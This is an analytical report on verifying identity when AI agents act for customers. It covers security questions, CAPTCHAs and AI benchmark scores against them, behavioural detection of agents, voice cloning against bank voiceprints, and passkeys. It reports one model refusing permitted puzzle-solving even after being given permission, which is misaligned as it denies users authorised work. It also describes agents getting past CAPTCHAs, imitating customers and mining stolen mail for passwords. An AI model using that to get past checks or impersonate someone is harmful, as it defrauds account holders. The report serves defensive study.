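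AI also makes stolen material easier to use. Carlini and colleagues ran language models over half a million emails from 150 Enron employees. One model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of the items it flagged as passwords were real. A standard scanning tool found about half as many, with more false alarms. The models cost between $60 and $100 to run, against $1.50 for the standard tool, but prices for language models have been falling quickly. A stolen mailbox may also contain mortgage letters, bank statements and birthday messages from relatives. A model can now search these for the answer to a bank's question, where a criminal once had to read them all.

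More obscure questions would be harder for agents to answer for a while, but the principal would also be less likely to answer them correctly without an agent or written records.

### Are the questions still good enough for human callers?

Porter thinks the questions still work reasonably well between humans. He suggests that call centres keep them for people and set up a separate route for AI agents, with digital proof of what the customer has authorised. The questions do still offer some protection, because many impostors are relatives, former partners or opportunists who have not compiled a file on the customer. In the 2009 study, untrusted acquaintances guessed only 17 per cent of answers.

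How much a right answer helps depends on how many impostors are well prepared. Suppose again that principals answer correctly 60 per cent of the time, impostors without a file 20 per cent, and impostors with an agent and a good file 90 per cent. If one impostor in four is in the last group, impostors overall succeed 37.5 per cent of the time, and the multiplier drops from 3 to 1.6. It reaches 1 when about 57 per cent are in that group, and beyond that a right answer counts against the caller. These are shares of attempts, not of criminals, so one person with software that calls all day could count for more than hundreds of prying relatives.

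A service might not notice the change for a long time. If 99 in 100 callers are genuine, then even if genuine callers pass only 0.67 times as often as impostors, about 66 genuine callers pass for every impostor who does.

Separate routes for people and agents also require the service to know which is calling. The customer's agent has a reason to identify itself if the service treats it well. An impostor's agent will choose the easier route, and while the human route accepts a date of birth and a pet's name, it will probably pretend to be a person. Services are not well placed to catch it. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* reports a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud prevention and so has an interest in the result, in which 52 per cent of banks could not tell good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40 per cent of organisations across all industries. Those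 figures cover online traffic, and an employee on the phone has even less to go on than a website, which can at least examine the device and the connection.

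## CAPTCHAs and what passing one shows

A service that wants separate routes for people and software has to tell them apart, and websites have mostly used CAPTCHAs to do it. The name stands loosely for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Websites needed such a test once software could use free online services in bulk. In November 1999, for example, the technology site Slashdot ran a poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted thousands of times, and students at MIT responded with their own. MIT won with 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, while no other school reached 1,000.

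Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003), in *CAPTCHA*, used this story to explain the test's purpose. Their other examples included programs that open thousands of free email accounts a minute and programs that try one password after another. In each case the harm comes from the number of attempts, so a website can prevent it without knowing who any visitor is.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

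The idea behind CAPTCHAs came from cryptography. Many ciphers are secure only while nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number. A CAPTCHA relies on a task that AI cannot yet do, such as reading a distorted word. Nobody can prove that a program will never pass, because the human brain passes and von Ahn and colleagues count it as a program. The test's security therefore depends on AI researchers agreeing that the task is hard.

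Their definition requires that at least a fraction α of people pass with a probability above β, and that any program that passes with a probability above η provide a solution to the hard AI problem. The designer must publish how the test works and may hide only the random choices used to generate each puzzle. A security question, by contrast, depends entirely on a secret and fails when the secret leaks.

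Von Ahn and colleagues called CAPTCHAs "win-win" because either a CAPTCHA holds and websites can tell people from software, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem in the process. They acknowledged that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually. They thought CAPTCHAs would still be useful, because each one only has to hold for the short time a visitor has to answer. A program that later breaks the CAPTCHA cannot vote in an online poll that has already closed, and the website can switch to a new problem.

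The gap between people's and programs' success rates (β − η) does not have to be large, because a website can require several puzzles. A program that passes one puzzle in ten will pass two in a row only once in a hundred. But the number of puzzles needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many puzzles.

### From distorted words to background scores

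AltaVista, an early search engine, built the first practical CAPTCHA to stop programs from registering web pages. Yahoo used one designed by von Ahn's group to protect email sign-ups. Both showed distorted text. reCAPTCHA, launched in 2007 and now owned by Google, had users transcribe words from scanned books that computers had failed to read.

Once software could read distorted text, websites switched to grids of photographs. When software could recognise the photographs too, companies introduced puzzles in which the visitor has to rotate an object, match icons or follow a rule. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes each change as a response to progress in AI, much as the 2003 paper anticipated.

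Many websites now show no puzzle unless something looks wrong. Version 3 of reCAPTCHA gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, based on the visitor's behaviour and browser, and the website decides what to do about low scores. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for four major CAPTCHA services on the landing pages of 350,174 popular websites. The researchers found at least one on 35,786 sites, and 67 per cent of those used version 3 of reCAPTCHA. The true number of sites is higher, because websites usually put CAPTCHAs on login and sign-up pages, which the researchers did not visit. Google has since moved reCAPTCHA into a wider product, Google Cloud Fraud Defense.

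Background scoring is often called a CAPTCHA, but it does not follow the 2003 idea. It relies on behavioural evidence such as pointer movements and gives the visitor no problem to solve, so beating it does not advance AI.

### How AI agents score

The fullest test of AI agents on ordinary puzzles is *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), a benchmark by Song, Su and colleagues (June 2026). It has ten types of puzzle. Some involve typing distorted text, clicking pictures or icons in a given order, dragging a slider, placing a jigsaw piece, or finding the patch missing from an image. Others involve choosing images by category, restoring a scrambled picture, rearranging a small board, or doing logic or arithmetic.

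Eight AI models tried to solve puzzles on simulated web pages. Each saw the page, clicked or dragged, saw the result and continued until it submitted an answer, ran out of attempts or steps, or reached a 20-minute limit. The table gives the percentage of puzzles each model solved. Song and colleagues made harder versions of five puzzle types. For eight types, they also ran a version that counted a right answer only if the recorded clicks and drags were consistent with actually solving the puzzle.

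| Model | Clean page | Cluttered page | Harder puzzles (5 types) | Process also checked (8 types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok 4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 20.2 | 20.8 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| GLM-5V | 16.2 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
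| Qwen-Max | 9.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

On clean pages, four of the models read distorted text perfectly, so the original CAPTCHA no longer stops them. Clicking icons in order was the hardest type on average, and even Opus 4.6 solved it only 55.5 per cent of the time. Surrounding web content and decoy buttons lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 11 points but did not lower GPT-5.4's. Checking how the models solved the CAPTCHAs had a much larger effect. On the same eight types, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0 to 23.8 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 71.3 to 45.0.

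The scores for individual puzzle types look noisy. GPT-5.4 solved 68.5 per cent of sliders on clean pages and 100 per cent on cluttered ones, though clutter is very unlikely to make sliders easier.

Song and colleagues call the agents "brittle" and conclude that they are not ready to stand in reliably for people on protected websites. That is reasonable for a customer who wants an agent to finish an errand, since the best model failed one puzzle in ten on clean pages and far more under stricter conditions. A website owner who wants to keep software out needs a different standard. Liu and colleagues argue that software should almost never succeed, and that even a 50 per cent pass rate is a critical failure for a defence. By that standard, the CAPTCHAs failed badly against the best model, which passed 90 per cent of them on clean pages. Even a model that passes 23.8 per cent of the time has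 about a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries.

The scores with process checking are also a poor guide to results on real websites, because the benchmark does not reproduce the full detection systems that companies run. Those systems could be stricter or looser than the benchmark's checks.

### How people score

Song and colleagues did not test any people, so their benchmark cannot show how 90 per cent compares with human performance. *VIPER Strike* (2026) offers a rough comparison. Ten university students and staff, aged 20 to 35, each tried 100 puzzles from each of four commercial providers. They solved between 87.6 and 95.4 per cent, depending on the provider, in about seven seconds per puzzle. The puzzles were different from Song and colleagues', but 90 per cent is within that range.

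The models in the HLL benchmark are also no longer the strongest. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* reported that the best agents still performed far below people on its 20 types of puzzle. Liu and colleagues later found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every instance of an older type, in which the solver chooses an animal, and 80 to 90 per cent of a harder type based on bingo. By November 2026, Ding, Zhai and colleagues wrote in *TuringSpace* that AI had largely solved the existing CAPTCHA benchmarks.

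Researchers have responded with new puzzles, as von Ahn and colleagues expected. Liu and colleagues designed 27 types. People solved nearly all the puzzles, while the AI models solved fewer than one in ten. Ding and colleagues object that several types rely on animation or timed clicks, which static screenshots cannot convey. A model may fail them because of how it views the page, and a different viewing method could remove people's advantage.

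Ding's own benchmark avoids timing. Its 125 puzzles test spatial reasoning with tasks such as moving a sofa round the corner of a corridor. Three of the researchers, who had not helped to build or review the puzzles, each played all of them once and solved 94.1 per cent, taking an average of 33 seconds per puzzle. At a medium reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1 per cent, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9 per cent. At its highest setting, GPT-6 Astra reached 83.2 per cent on one of the three sets of puzzles.

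The 20-point gap is real, but passing one of these puzzles is weak evidence that a visitor is human. It multiplies the odds that the visitor is a person rather than GPT-6 Astra by 0.941 / 0.741, or about 1.27. If half the visitors are software that passes as often as GPT-6 Astra, 44 per cent of those who pass are software.

Repetition helps, but it takes people more time. If the website picks nine puzzles at random and requires a right answer to all of them, the multiplier rises to about 8.6, but a person would need five minutes, and 42 per cent of people would make at least one mistake. If the website allows one mistake, about 90 per cent of people pass, but so does 28 per cent of the software, and the multiplier drops to 3.2.

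Typical visitors would probably score lower than the three AI researchers who set the human figure with no time limit. The gap may also close soon. Training on puzzles of the same kinds raised a small model's score from 1.6 to 33.1 per cent, slightly above the best large open-weight model in the test.

### Paying a person to pass

The "win-win" argument leaves out a third outcome, in which someone with a program hires a person to solve the puzzle. The CAPTCHA works as designed, because a person did solve it, but the program gets in and AI research makes no progress.

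Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010), in *Re: CAPTCHAs*, studied this trade as customers and as workers. For about five months, they sent a puzzle every five minutes to as many as eight solving services, using CAPTCHAs from 25 popular websites and from reCAPTCHA. All but one of the services got 86 to 89 per cent right, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Customers commonly paid $1 to $2 per thousand puzzles. Workers' pay had fallen from as much as $10 per thousand in 2007 to as little as 50 cents in 2010. At that rate, somebody who needs ten seconds per puzzle earns about 18 cents an hour.

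One of the services tried to keep out Western visitors with a question much like a security question. It asked them to type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic. A right answer showed at most that the visitor knew some Russian politics, and the American researchers got an account.

CAPTCHA-solving software was a niche product at the time. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a $10,000 program with 30 per cent accuracy would need more than 65 million uses to become cheaper than low-cost human labour, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that. AI models have largely removed this obstacle, because one general model can attempt many kinds of puzzle.

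Paying people to solve CAPTCHAs may still be cheaper than using an AI model. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) gives a price of $1 to $4 per thousand solved by people. Ousat and colleagues list seven commercial services that charge between 10 cents and $5 per thousand, though some may use software. *COGNITION* (2025) estimated that each successful solution by an AI model cost less than 10 cents on the types it handled well, and 10 to 100 times more on six harder types. Even at one cent each, a thousand AI solutions would cost $10. But AI prices have been falling, and an agent already working on the page does not need to send the puzzle to anyone else.

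Princeton CITP's *Cheap CAPTCHA Solving Changes the Security Game* describes a CAPTCHA as requiring a small amount of human attention for entry. Motoyama and colleagues suggest comparing the price of a solution with the value of whatever the CAPTCHA protects. At $1 to $4 per thousand solutions, 10,000 fake accounts cost $10 to $40, which can deter a spammer who expects to earn less than that from them, but an impostor trying to get into a single bank account pays less than half a cent.

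### A person, but which person?

Suppose there were a CAPTCHA that every person passed, all software failed, and nobody could pay others to solve. It would be a perfect test of personhood, but it would still admit a human impostor and reject the customer's own AI agent. Since the customer and the human impostor would both always pass, a pass would leave the odds between them unchanged.

Paid solvers let an impostor's agent get past the puzzle for a fraction of a cent, while the honest customer's agent may stop. *Open CaptchaWorld* reports that puzzles often prevent agents from finishing real tasks, especially on shopping sites and login pages. Agents sometimes stop out of caution rather than inability. Ding and colleagues told every model that it had permission to solve the puzzles, but some still paused to ask, and Gemini 4 Argon kept refusing in five attempts. A criminal can choose a less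 careful tool or hire a worker, so a CAPTCHA may exclude considerate software more effectively than hostile software.

The customer can also solve the puzzle when the agent gets stuck, but having to be available defeats part of the purpose of sending an agent. Passing the test then shows that a person was present for a few seconds, but not that this person owns the account, controls the agent or has approved what it does next.

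Some websites, such as those running polls, have good reason to refuse all software, including software that a customer has authorised. A perfect CAPTCHA would have stopped the students' voting programs in 1999, but not a student voting many times by hand. Proving that each voter is a different person takes another kind of evidence, such as a credential issued once to each person.

### What the puzzles cost people

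The 2003 definition requires only that some fraction of people can pass. A CAPTCHA that excludes every blind visitor could satisfy it if that fraction is low enough. Von Ahn and colleagues recognised that success may depend on a person's first language or on a sensory disability, such as colour blindness when the test involves distinguishing colours.

The studies of human performance provide little evidence about the people most likely to struggle. *VIPER Strike* tested only volunteers aged 20 to 35 and cautions that its results may not apply more widely. In Ding's paper, the human players were three of its authors. Visitors who cannot see may be unable to pass a puzzle based on photographs, and those without a steady hand may be unable to drag a piece into place. Some websites offer an audio version, but it does not help somebody who is both deaf and blind.

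People with no disability also fail puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues examined 1,025 puzzles by hand and could not solve 16 of them, including seven that were completely unreadable. The workers paid to solve puzzles had median error rates of 10 to 20 per cent, depending on the service. Even fairly simple puzzles can drive customers away from websites.

These burdens tend to grow as AI improves, because designers have to look for tasks that are harder for software. The volunteers in *VIPER Strike* needed about seven seconds for a commercial puzzle, and Ding's players needed 33 for a spatial one. If a website showed a spatial puzzle to 100,000 visitors a day and they did as well as Ding's players, it would take about 920 hours of their time, and 5,900 of them would fail the first attempt.

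Background scoring spares most visitors the puzzle, which is a large part of why providers adopted it, but visitors with a low score may still get one. For some disabled people, an AI agent that reads pages and fills in forms could be the easiest way to use a website, and a CAPTCHA that blocks all software would block that agent too.

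## Typing, mouse and voice patterns

Services use background scoring to assess visitors by their behaviour instead of setting them a puzzle. They can use the same kind of evidence, such as typing rhythm or voice, to recognise a particular customer. The customer has nothing to remember and may not notice the check.

### How a behavioural check reaches a decision

A check that recognises a particular person starts with enrolment. The service records the customer typing, moving a mouse or speaking, and stores measurements from the recording as the customer's profile. When someone later claims to be that customer, the service takes the same measurements and scores their similarity to the profile. It accepts the claimant if the score reaches a threshold.

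Even the real customer rarely gets a perfect score. People type differently when they are tired or have a new keyboard, and microphones and other sensors add noise. Some impostors also resemble the customer. The table shows the effect at three thresholds, using made-up error rates for 10,000 logins, 100 of them by impostors.

| Threshold | Customers rejected | Impostors accepted | Customers turned away (of 9,900) | Impostors let in (of 100) |
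|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1% | 20% | 99 | 20 |
| Middling | 5% | 5% | 495 | 5 |
| Strict | 20% | 1% | 1,980 | 1 |

Passing a strict threshold multiplies the odds that the claimant is the customer by 80, compared with about 5 for a lenient one. But the strict threshold turns away 1,881 more customers to stop 19 more impostors. According to NIST, services usually choose a threshold that keeps impostors out, because a rejected customer can often try again or use another method.

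For biometric logins, NIST allows at most one false match in 10,000 comparisons with impostors, a limit that applies to every demographic group. It also recommends that the system reject the right person less than 5 per cent of the time. At those limits, a match would multiply the odds that the person is genuine by 9,500, whereas the best pair of security questions in Google's data multiplied them by 59.

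NIST's limit covers only "zero-effort" impostors, who present their own fingerprint or face and hope it matches, not impostors who imitate the customer. NIST gives this as one reason it doesn't accept a biometric on its own.

### Recognising a person and detecting software

A service that only checks whether visitors are human does not need a profile of each customer. Its developers collect recordings of many people and of software using websites, and train a program called a classifier to tell them apart. The classifier scores a new visitor by how closely its behavior resembles that of people in general, and choosing the threshold involves the same trade-off between errors.

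Researchers have also begun to ask which agent is visiting, a question that needs its own methods. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour depends partly on what a person has asked it to do, so recognising agents differs from recognising individual people by their habits.

### Agents that pass as people

Classifiers built before AI agents became common usually had two categories, human and bot, where a bot was a program following a fixed script. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the Technical University of Munich, tested how such classifiers handle agents. The researchers used a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, 5,000 bot sessions they simulated, and 1,025 sessions they recorded in which Anthropic's Claude operated a browser to do ten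 tasks, such as filling in a form or logging in.

They trained four classifiers on human and bot sessions only, then tested them on the agent sessions. A simple neural network classified 39.1 per cent of the agent sessions, about 400, as human. A more elaborate neural network classified 34.5 per cent as human, and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified 30.0 per cent as human. The fourth classifier, also based on decision trees, classified none as human.

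The researchers then added a third category, "agent", and trained three types of classifier on examples of all three categories. They trained each type ten times, using a different random selection of data each time, and none of the 30 runs misclassified an agent. The classifiers also caught all 1,274 test sessions in which the researchers had disguised the agent's behaviour, using four methods of increasing sophistication.

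Choudhary and colleagues call the original gap structural, because a classifier with two categories has no correct place to put an agent. Their results only partly support this, since the fourth classifier had the same two categories and caught every agent. They call that success brittle because it relied on coincidental signs, but those signs largely overlap with the ones they later identify as the main evidence of an agent. They also acknowledge that a two-category classifier would catch agents if its training data labelled them as bots. The lack of agents in the training data better explains the three failures. The third category is still useful, because it lets a service treat agents differently from both people and ordinary bots.

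A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. Each run held back only about 154 agent sessions for testing, so zero errors is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 97.6 per cent. The people solved CAPTCHAs while the agents filled in forms and read pages, so a classifier might have learned to recognise the task rather than the agent. When the researchers removed every measurement that depended on the task, the classifiers still caught all the agents.

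People fared slightly worse. Each classifier labelled between 0.7 and 1.5 per cent of human sessions as bots. On a website with 100,000 visitors a day, that would be 700 to 1,500 people. The figure is rough because the bots were simulated, and the researchers deliberately made some of them resemble people.

### What gives an agent away

The researchers expected agents to show a distinctive rhythm, pausing while the AI model processes the page and then acting in a burst. They designed several measurements to capture this rhythm, but still detected every agent after removing them all. The useful evidence came from the automation software that carries out the model's decisions in the browser. Whatever the model decides, this software operates a web page differently from a person with a mouse and keyboard.

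The classifier therefore detects a way of operating a browser, and a script with no AI might look much the same if it used the same automation software. Choudhary and colleagues tested only one automation tool, but they expect their result to extend to others that control the browser through the same channel. They think their detector would probably miss agents that control the whole computer instead of just the browser. Some commercial agents already work that way.

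Detection therefore depends on engineering choices that a software update can change. A company that rebuilt its agent to make it faster, for example, could accidentally make it undetectable.

The AI model does leave some trace of its own. For *Known By Their Actions* (2026), Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues had 14 models do research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon, all using the same automation software. They trained a classifier to identify the model from each visit's actions and timing. They scored it with F1, which falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms and reaches 100 per cent when it does neither. The classifier scored 96 per cent for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks, and above 70 for most models. Random guessing would score about 7.

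When Lugoloobi and colleagues switched to different automation software, the same classifier did little better than chance. Training it on data from both programs brought the average score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. So a website can train a classifier to recognise a particular model running in particular software, but has to retrain it when the software changes.

Lugoloobi and colleagues regard this recognition as a danger to the agent's user. A hostile website could take the same measurements that help a bank spot agents, work out which model is visiting, and hijack the agent with an attack known to work on that model.

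### Seven commercial and open-source agents

The Munich study used one AI model and one automation tool. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) compared seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, with 56 university students. The agents and students did the same three tasks on a website built for the study: booking a flight, shopping and taking part in a forum. This removes the mismatch between human and agent tasks in the Munich data.

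A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour separated the students and the seven agents almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 99.9 per cent. The agents also differed from one another. Two of them have public source code, and Wang and colleagues traced much of their behaviour to specific instructions in that code. This fits the Munich finding that the evidence comes from the software around the model.

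The classifier's scores dropped to between 63 and 80 per cent, depending on the task, when it was trained on two tasks and tested on the third. Confusing one agent with another also lowers the score, so the drop does not show how often the classifier mistook an agent for a person. Adding technical details about the browser and computer raised the scores to between 93 and 97 per cent. Those scores may be optimistic, because the locally run agents used a few laboratory computers while the students used their own. A customer's agent may run on the customer's computer and so have the same technical details as the customer.

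This evidence also takes time to collect. The classifier kept improving for about three minutes when it used behaviour alone, and needed about one minute when it also used the technical details. A login can be over in seconds, so the evidence is better suited to monitoring a visit in progress than to deciding whether to let someone in.

Wang and colleagues also tested a defence that many websites already have, the AI-blocking settings in the free service from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites. Six of the seven agents completed all their tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which appears in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself. The study did not cover Cloudflare's paid products, which may do better.

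None of the seven agents tried to disguise itself. Wang and colleagues expect an arms race in which agents become more like people. The Munich results suggest that disguise is harder than it seems for agents that keep the same automation software, but developers can change that software.

### Voiceprints and cloned voices

A voiceprint check follows the same steps as one for typing. The customer enrols by speaking, the bank stores measurements of the voice, and a later caller has to sound similar enough. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says AI Has ‘Defeated’ Bank Voice ID Protections* reports that the method became popular for wealthier bank customers more than a decade ago, and that callers typically had to speak a set phrase. Many banks promoted it with the slogan "Your voice is your password", according to American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*.

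Voice-cloning software can now use a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI had "fully defeated" voiceprints and warned of a coming fraud crisis.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested a speaker-recognition system against cloned voices. They took recordings of 50 Mandarin speakers, 20 minutes from each, and cloned every voice with three freely available programs. They then played the clones to the system, whose threshold was set to accept only one ordinary impostor in 10,000, which is NIST's limit. It accepted 43.1 per cent of the attempts with one cloning program, 56.2 per cent with another and 82.7 per cent with the third.

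A clone was therefore at least 4,000 times as likely to pass as a stranger using their own voice. Even if the system always recognised the real customer, a match would multiply the odds that the caller was the customer rather than a clone by only 1.2 for the best of the three cloning programs and 2.3 for the worst. Hong and colleagues trained the system themselves from a published design, though the paper's abstract calls it commercial, so a bank's product could do better or worse.

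Banks can add a second program that looks for signs of synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues also tested one of these detectors. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, was 0.83 per cent when the fake speech came from the same cloning programs as the training data. The rate rose to 24.84 per cent on a small set of 326 clips that included speech from eight newer systems. At that threshold, the detector accepts about a quarter of the fakes and rejects about a quarter of the genuine speakers.

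Background noise, which is common on phone calls, raised the detector's error rate from 0.83 to 16.24 per cent. Training the detector on noisy recordings cut that to 2.55 per cent, so noise looks manageable. New voice-cloning systems are harder to prepare for. Hong and colleagues say that they appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years, and the impostor chooses which system to use.

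Suppose a bank used both programs and an impostor's clone had a 56 per cent chance of passing the voiceprint check and a 25 per cent chance of passing the detector. If the two results were independent, 14 per cent of cloned calls would get through. The detector would also wrongly flag a quarter of the bank's real customers. A looser setting would flag fewer customers but let more clones through.

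### Warnings to banks

NIST's 2025 guidelines forbid voice comparison as a way of logging in, but banks need not follow them. In *To Do* (2024), the Washington think tank ITIF asked financial regulators to stop banks from relying on voice alone. A coordinating council for the US financial industry has since published papers on fake photos, videos and voices. In CFOtech UK, Jeremy Grant of the Better Identity Coalition, an industry group, said that fighting AI fraud "starts with hardening our identity and authentication infrastructure".

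McConvey (2026) reports in *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* that the vendors Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop are also adding continuous detection of fraud and AI agents during conversations. A longer sample gives a detector more data, but a detector that was not trained on a particular cloning system could still miss it throughout the call.

Cloned voices also fool people directly, and a voiceprint check may not help when they do. In September 2026, Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* described a fraud at Fideuram, a private bank owned by Intesa Sanpaolo. Its chairman received a request he believed was genuine and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers to foreign accounts. TechSpot's *Scammers used an AI voice clone and a fake WhatsApp message* put the sum at €95 million. A check on the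 chairman's voice would have correctly accepted him, because he gave the order himself. The bank needed a check on the person who had contacted him.

### Why an honest agent fails

A check on the customer's own habits will normally reject the customer's authorised agent. The stored profile describes how the customer types, and the agent types differently, so the similarity score is low. The score stays low even if the customer has given permission and the agent states that it is software acting for the customer.

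The agent could pass only by imitating the customer, which deceives the service, and an impostor's agent with a recording of the customer's typing could try the same. Similarly, an agent that phones with its own synthetic voice fails the voiceprint check. A clone of the customer's voice, like the one Joshua Browder said he used to call Wells Fargo, may pass, but a synthetic-speech detector ought to flag the call.

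Telling agents apart from people and bots would make Porter's separate routes possible, but it would not show whose agent it is. Identifying the AI model adds almost nothing, since the customer and the impostor may be using the same product.

A customer may also log in personally and then hand the visit over to an agent. NIST allows services to watch for this kind of change during a visit, including by monitoring typing rhythm. If a service suspects fraud, NIST recommends that it ask the person to log in again, end the visit or alert its staff. An honest customer could face repeated interruptions, but a new login at least lets them confirm that they are there.

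NIST lets a service use behaviour and other signs of possible fraud to reduce the risk of letting in the wrong person, but these signs cannot "substitute for an authentication factor". If a login requires a password and a physical device, a familiar typing rhythm cannot make up for a missing device. US bank regulators have been more permissive. Their 2021 guidance listed behavioural biometrics among authentication solutions, alongside one-time passwords and checks on the customer's device, according to Biometric Update's *US financial regulators cite biometrics in urging stricter customer authentication*.

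NIST also requires services to test whether their fraud signals work and whether they harm particular groups of users. Someone who controls a computer by voice or with assistive software may also produce unusual typing and mouse movements. The studies of agents offer little guidance on such users, because Wang and colleagues recruited only undergraduates and the Munich team's human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs.

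## Keys, devices and proofs that a person is present

A cryptographic key produces a response that is either right or wrong, so checking it requires no threshold, unlike a check on typing or voice. Ordinary customers mostly use such keys as *passkeys*, which are secret keys that a phone, computer or password manager stores for one website and uses to log in there. The customer never sees the key and so cannot tell it to anyone.

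### Logging in with a passkey

The customer registers a passkey once for each website. The device generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service, which stores it with the account. The device can sign a message with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

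Each later login takes four steps:

1. The service sends a challenge, which is a long random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser passes the website's address to the device, and the device looks for a passkey that belongs to that address.
3. The device prompts the customer to unlock the passkey with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN. It checks this itself and sends neither the fingerprint nor the PIN to the service.
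4. The device signs the challenge together with the website's address, and the service checks the signature against the public key on file.

A criminal who records the whole exchange cannot reuse it, because the next login has a new challenge. A fake copy of the bank's website fails at the second step, because its address is different and the device holds no passkey for it. NIST calls this phishing resistance and requires it to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Codes sent by text message do not qualify, because the customer types them in by hand, so a fake website can collect a code and enter it on the real site within seconds.

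Facts about the principal, such as those Chen and colleagues' agent collected, would not help an attacker sign a number the bank has just generated. Guessing the key is hopeless, since NIST's minimum strength of 112 bits corresponds to roughly 5 × 10³³ possibilities. Breaking into the bank's records doesn't help either, because the bank stores only public keys, which a thief can't use to log in.

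Personal facts can still help someone who steals the device, since some people use a birthday as their PIN. NIST limits this risk by requiring a lockout after at most ten wrong entries in a row. Ten random guesses would find a four-digit PIN, the shortest NIST allows, in one theft out of 1,000, and a six-digit PIN in one out of 100,000.

An impostor without the device could try to register a new passkey on the principal's account. Before a service adds a key, NIST requires the customer to log in with about the same level of security as the new key would provide. The service must also notify the customer separately. To add a key from a second device, the customer copies a single-use code between the two devices within ten minutes. NIST warns that a criminal may trick the customer into handing over that code.

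A passkey login therefore accepts the principal and refuses the human impostor and the impostor's agent, unless they steal the device or get their own key added to the account. The principal's authorised agent gets in only if the principal lets it use the device, the key or an account that is already logged in.

### Hardware keys and synced keys

Some passkeys never leave the device that created them. A protected chip, or a separate device called a security key, generates and stores the private key and signs with it internally, so other software on the computer cannot read the key. A login with such a passkey shows that whoever is logging in controls that hardware.

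Other passkeys are *synced*: a password manager or a phone's cloud account copies them to the customer's other devices. A customer who loses a phone can then log in from a laptop. NIST considers keys that cannot be copied more secure. A login with a synced key shows that someone controls either one of the customer's devices or the account that copies the keys. A criminal who takes over that account may get all the keys at once.

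ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, calls passkeys "device bound", but only hardware passkeys are. An agent that can use the customer's password manager may be able to log in by itself with a passkey stored there, but it cannot press the button on a physical security key.

A service can ask for proof that a key is stored in genuine hardware. This proof, called *attestation*, is a signed statement about the device's maker, its security features and the key's properties. The device normally sends it when the customer registers the key. A program that imitates a security key can't produce the statement because it lacks the maker's signing key.

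NIST recommends that US agencies check attestation for their own staff and contractors, but advises against requiring it of the general public because few of the public's devices support it. A bank that serves the general public therefore often has no proof of whether its customers' keys can be copied. Even with attestation, the bank learns only about the hardware and has no evidence of who is holding it.

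### NIST's three levels

NIST sorts logins into three authentication assurance levels, which differ in how much effort an attacker would need to defeat them.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One factor, such as a password | Two different factors | A cryptographic key plus a PIN, password or biometric |
| Resistance to fake websites | Optional | Service must offer it | Required |
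| Deliberate act by the user | Optional | Recommended | Required |
| Keys that can be copied | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Time before a new login | 30 days | 24 hours, or 1 hour idle | 12 hours, or 15 minutes idle |

Federal agencies must use at least level 2 wherever they make personal information available online. A synced passkey can meet level 2 but never level 3.

Level 3 requires a deliberate act to stop malicious software from using a key without its owner noticing. The owner has to respond to each login request, for example by pressing a button on the security key, plugging it in again or entering a PIN. A phone's front camera may capture the owner's face while they are doing something else, so NIST requires a tap or a similar act as well as a glance.

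An agent that runs on the customer's laptop cannot complete a level 3 login alone when the security key has a button, because somebody has to touch the key. That touch approves the login but does not show that the person has seen or approved what the agent does afterwards.

### An agent in a logged-in session

After a login, the service gives the browser a session secret, usually in a small file called a cookie. The browser sends this secret with every later request, and the service accepts the requests without checking the key again. Suppose the principal logs in with a fingerprint and then tells an agent in the same browser to pay a bill. The payment request carries the right session secret, as if the principal had clicked the button. The same happens when the principal gives an agent an unlocked phone.

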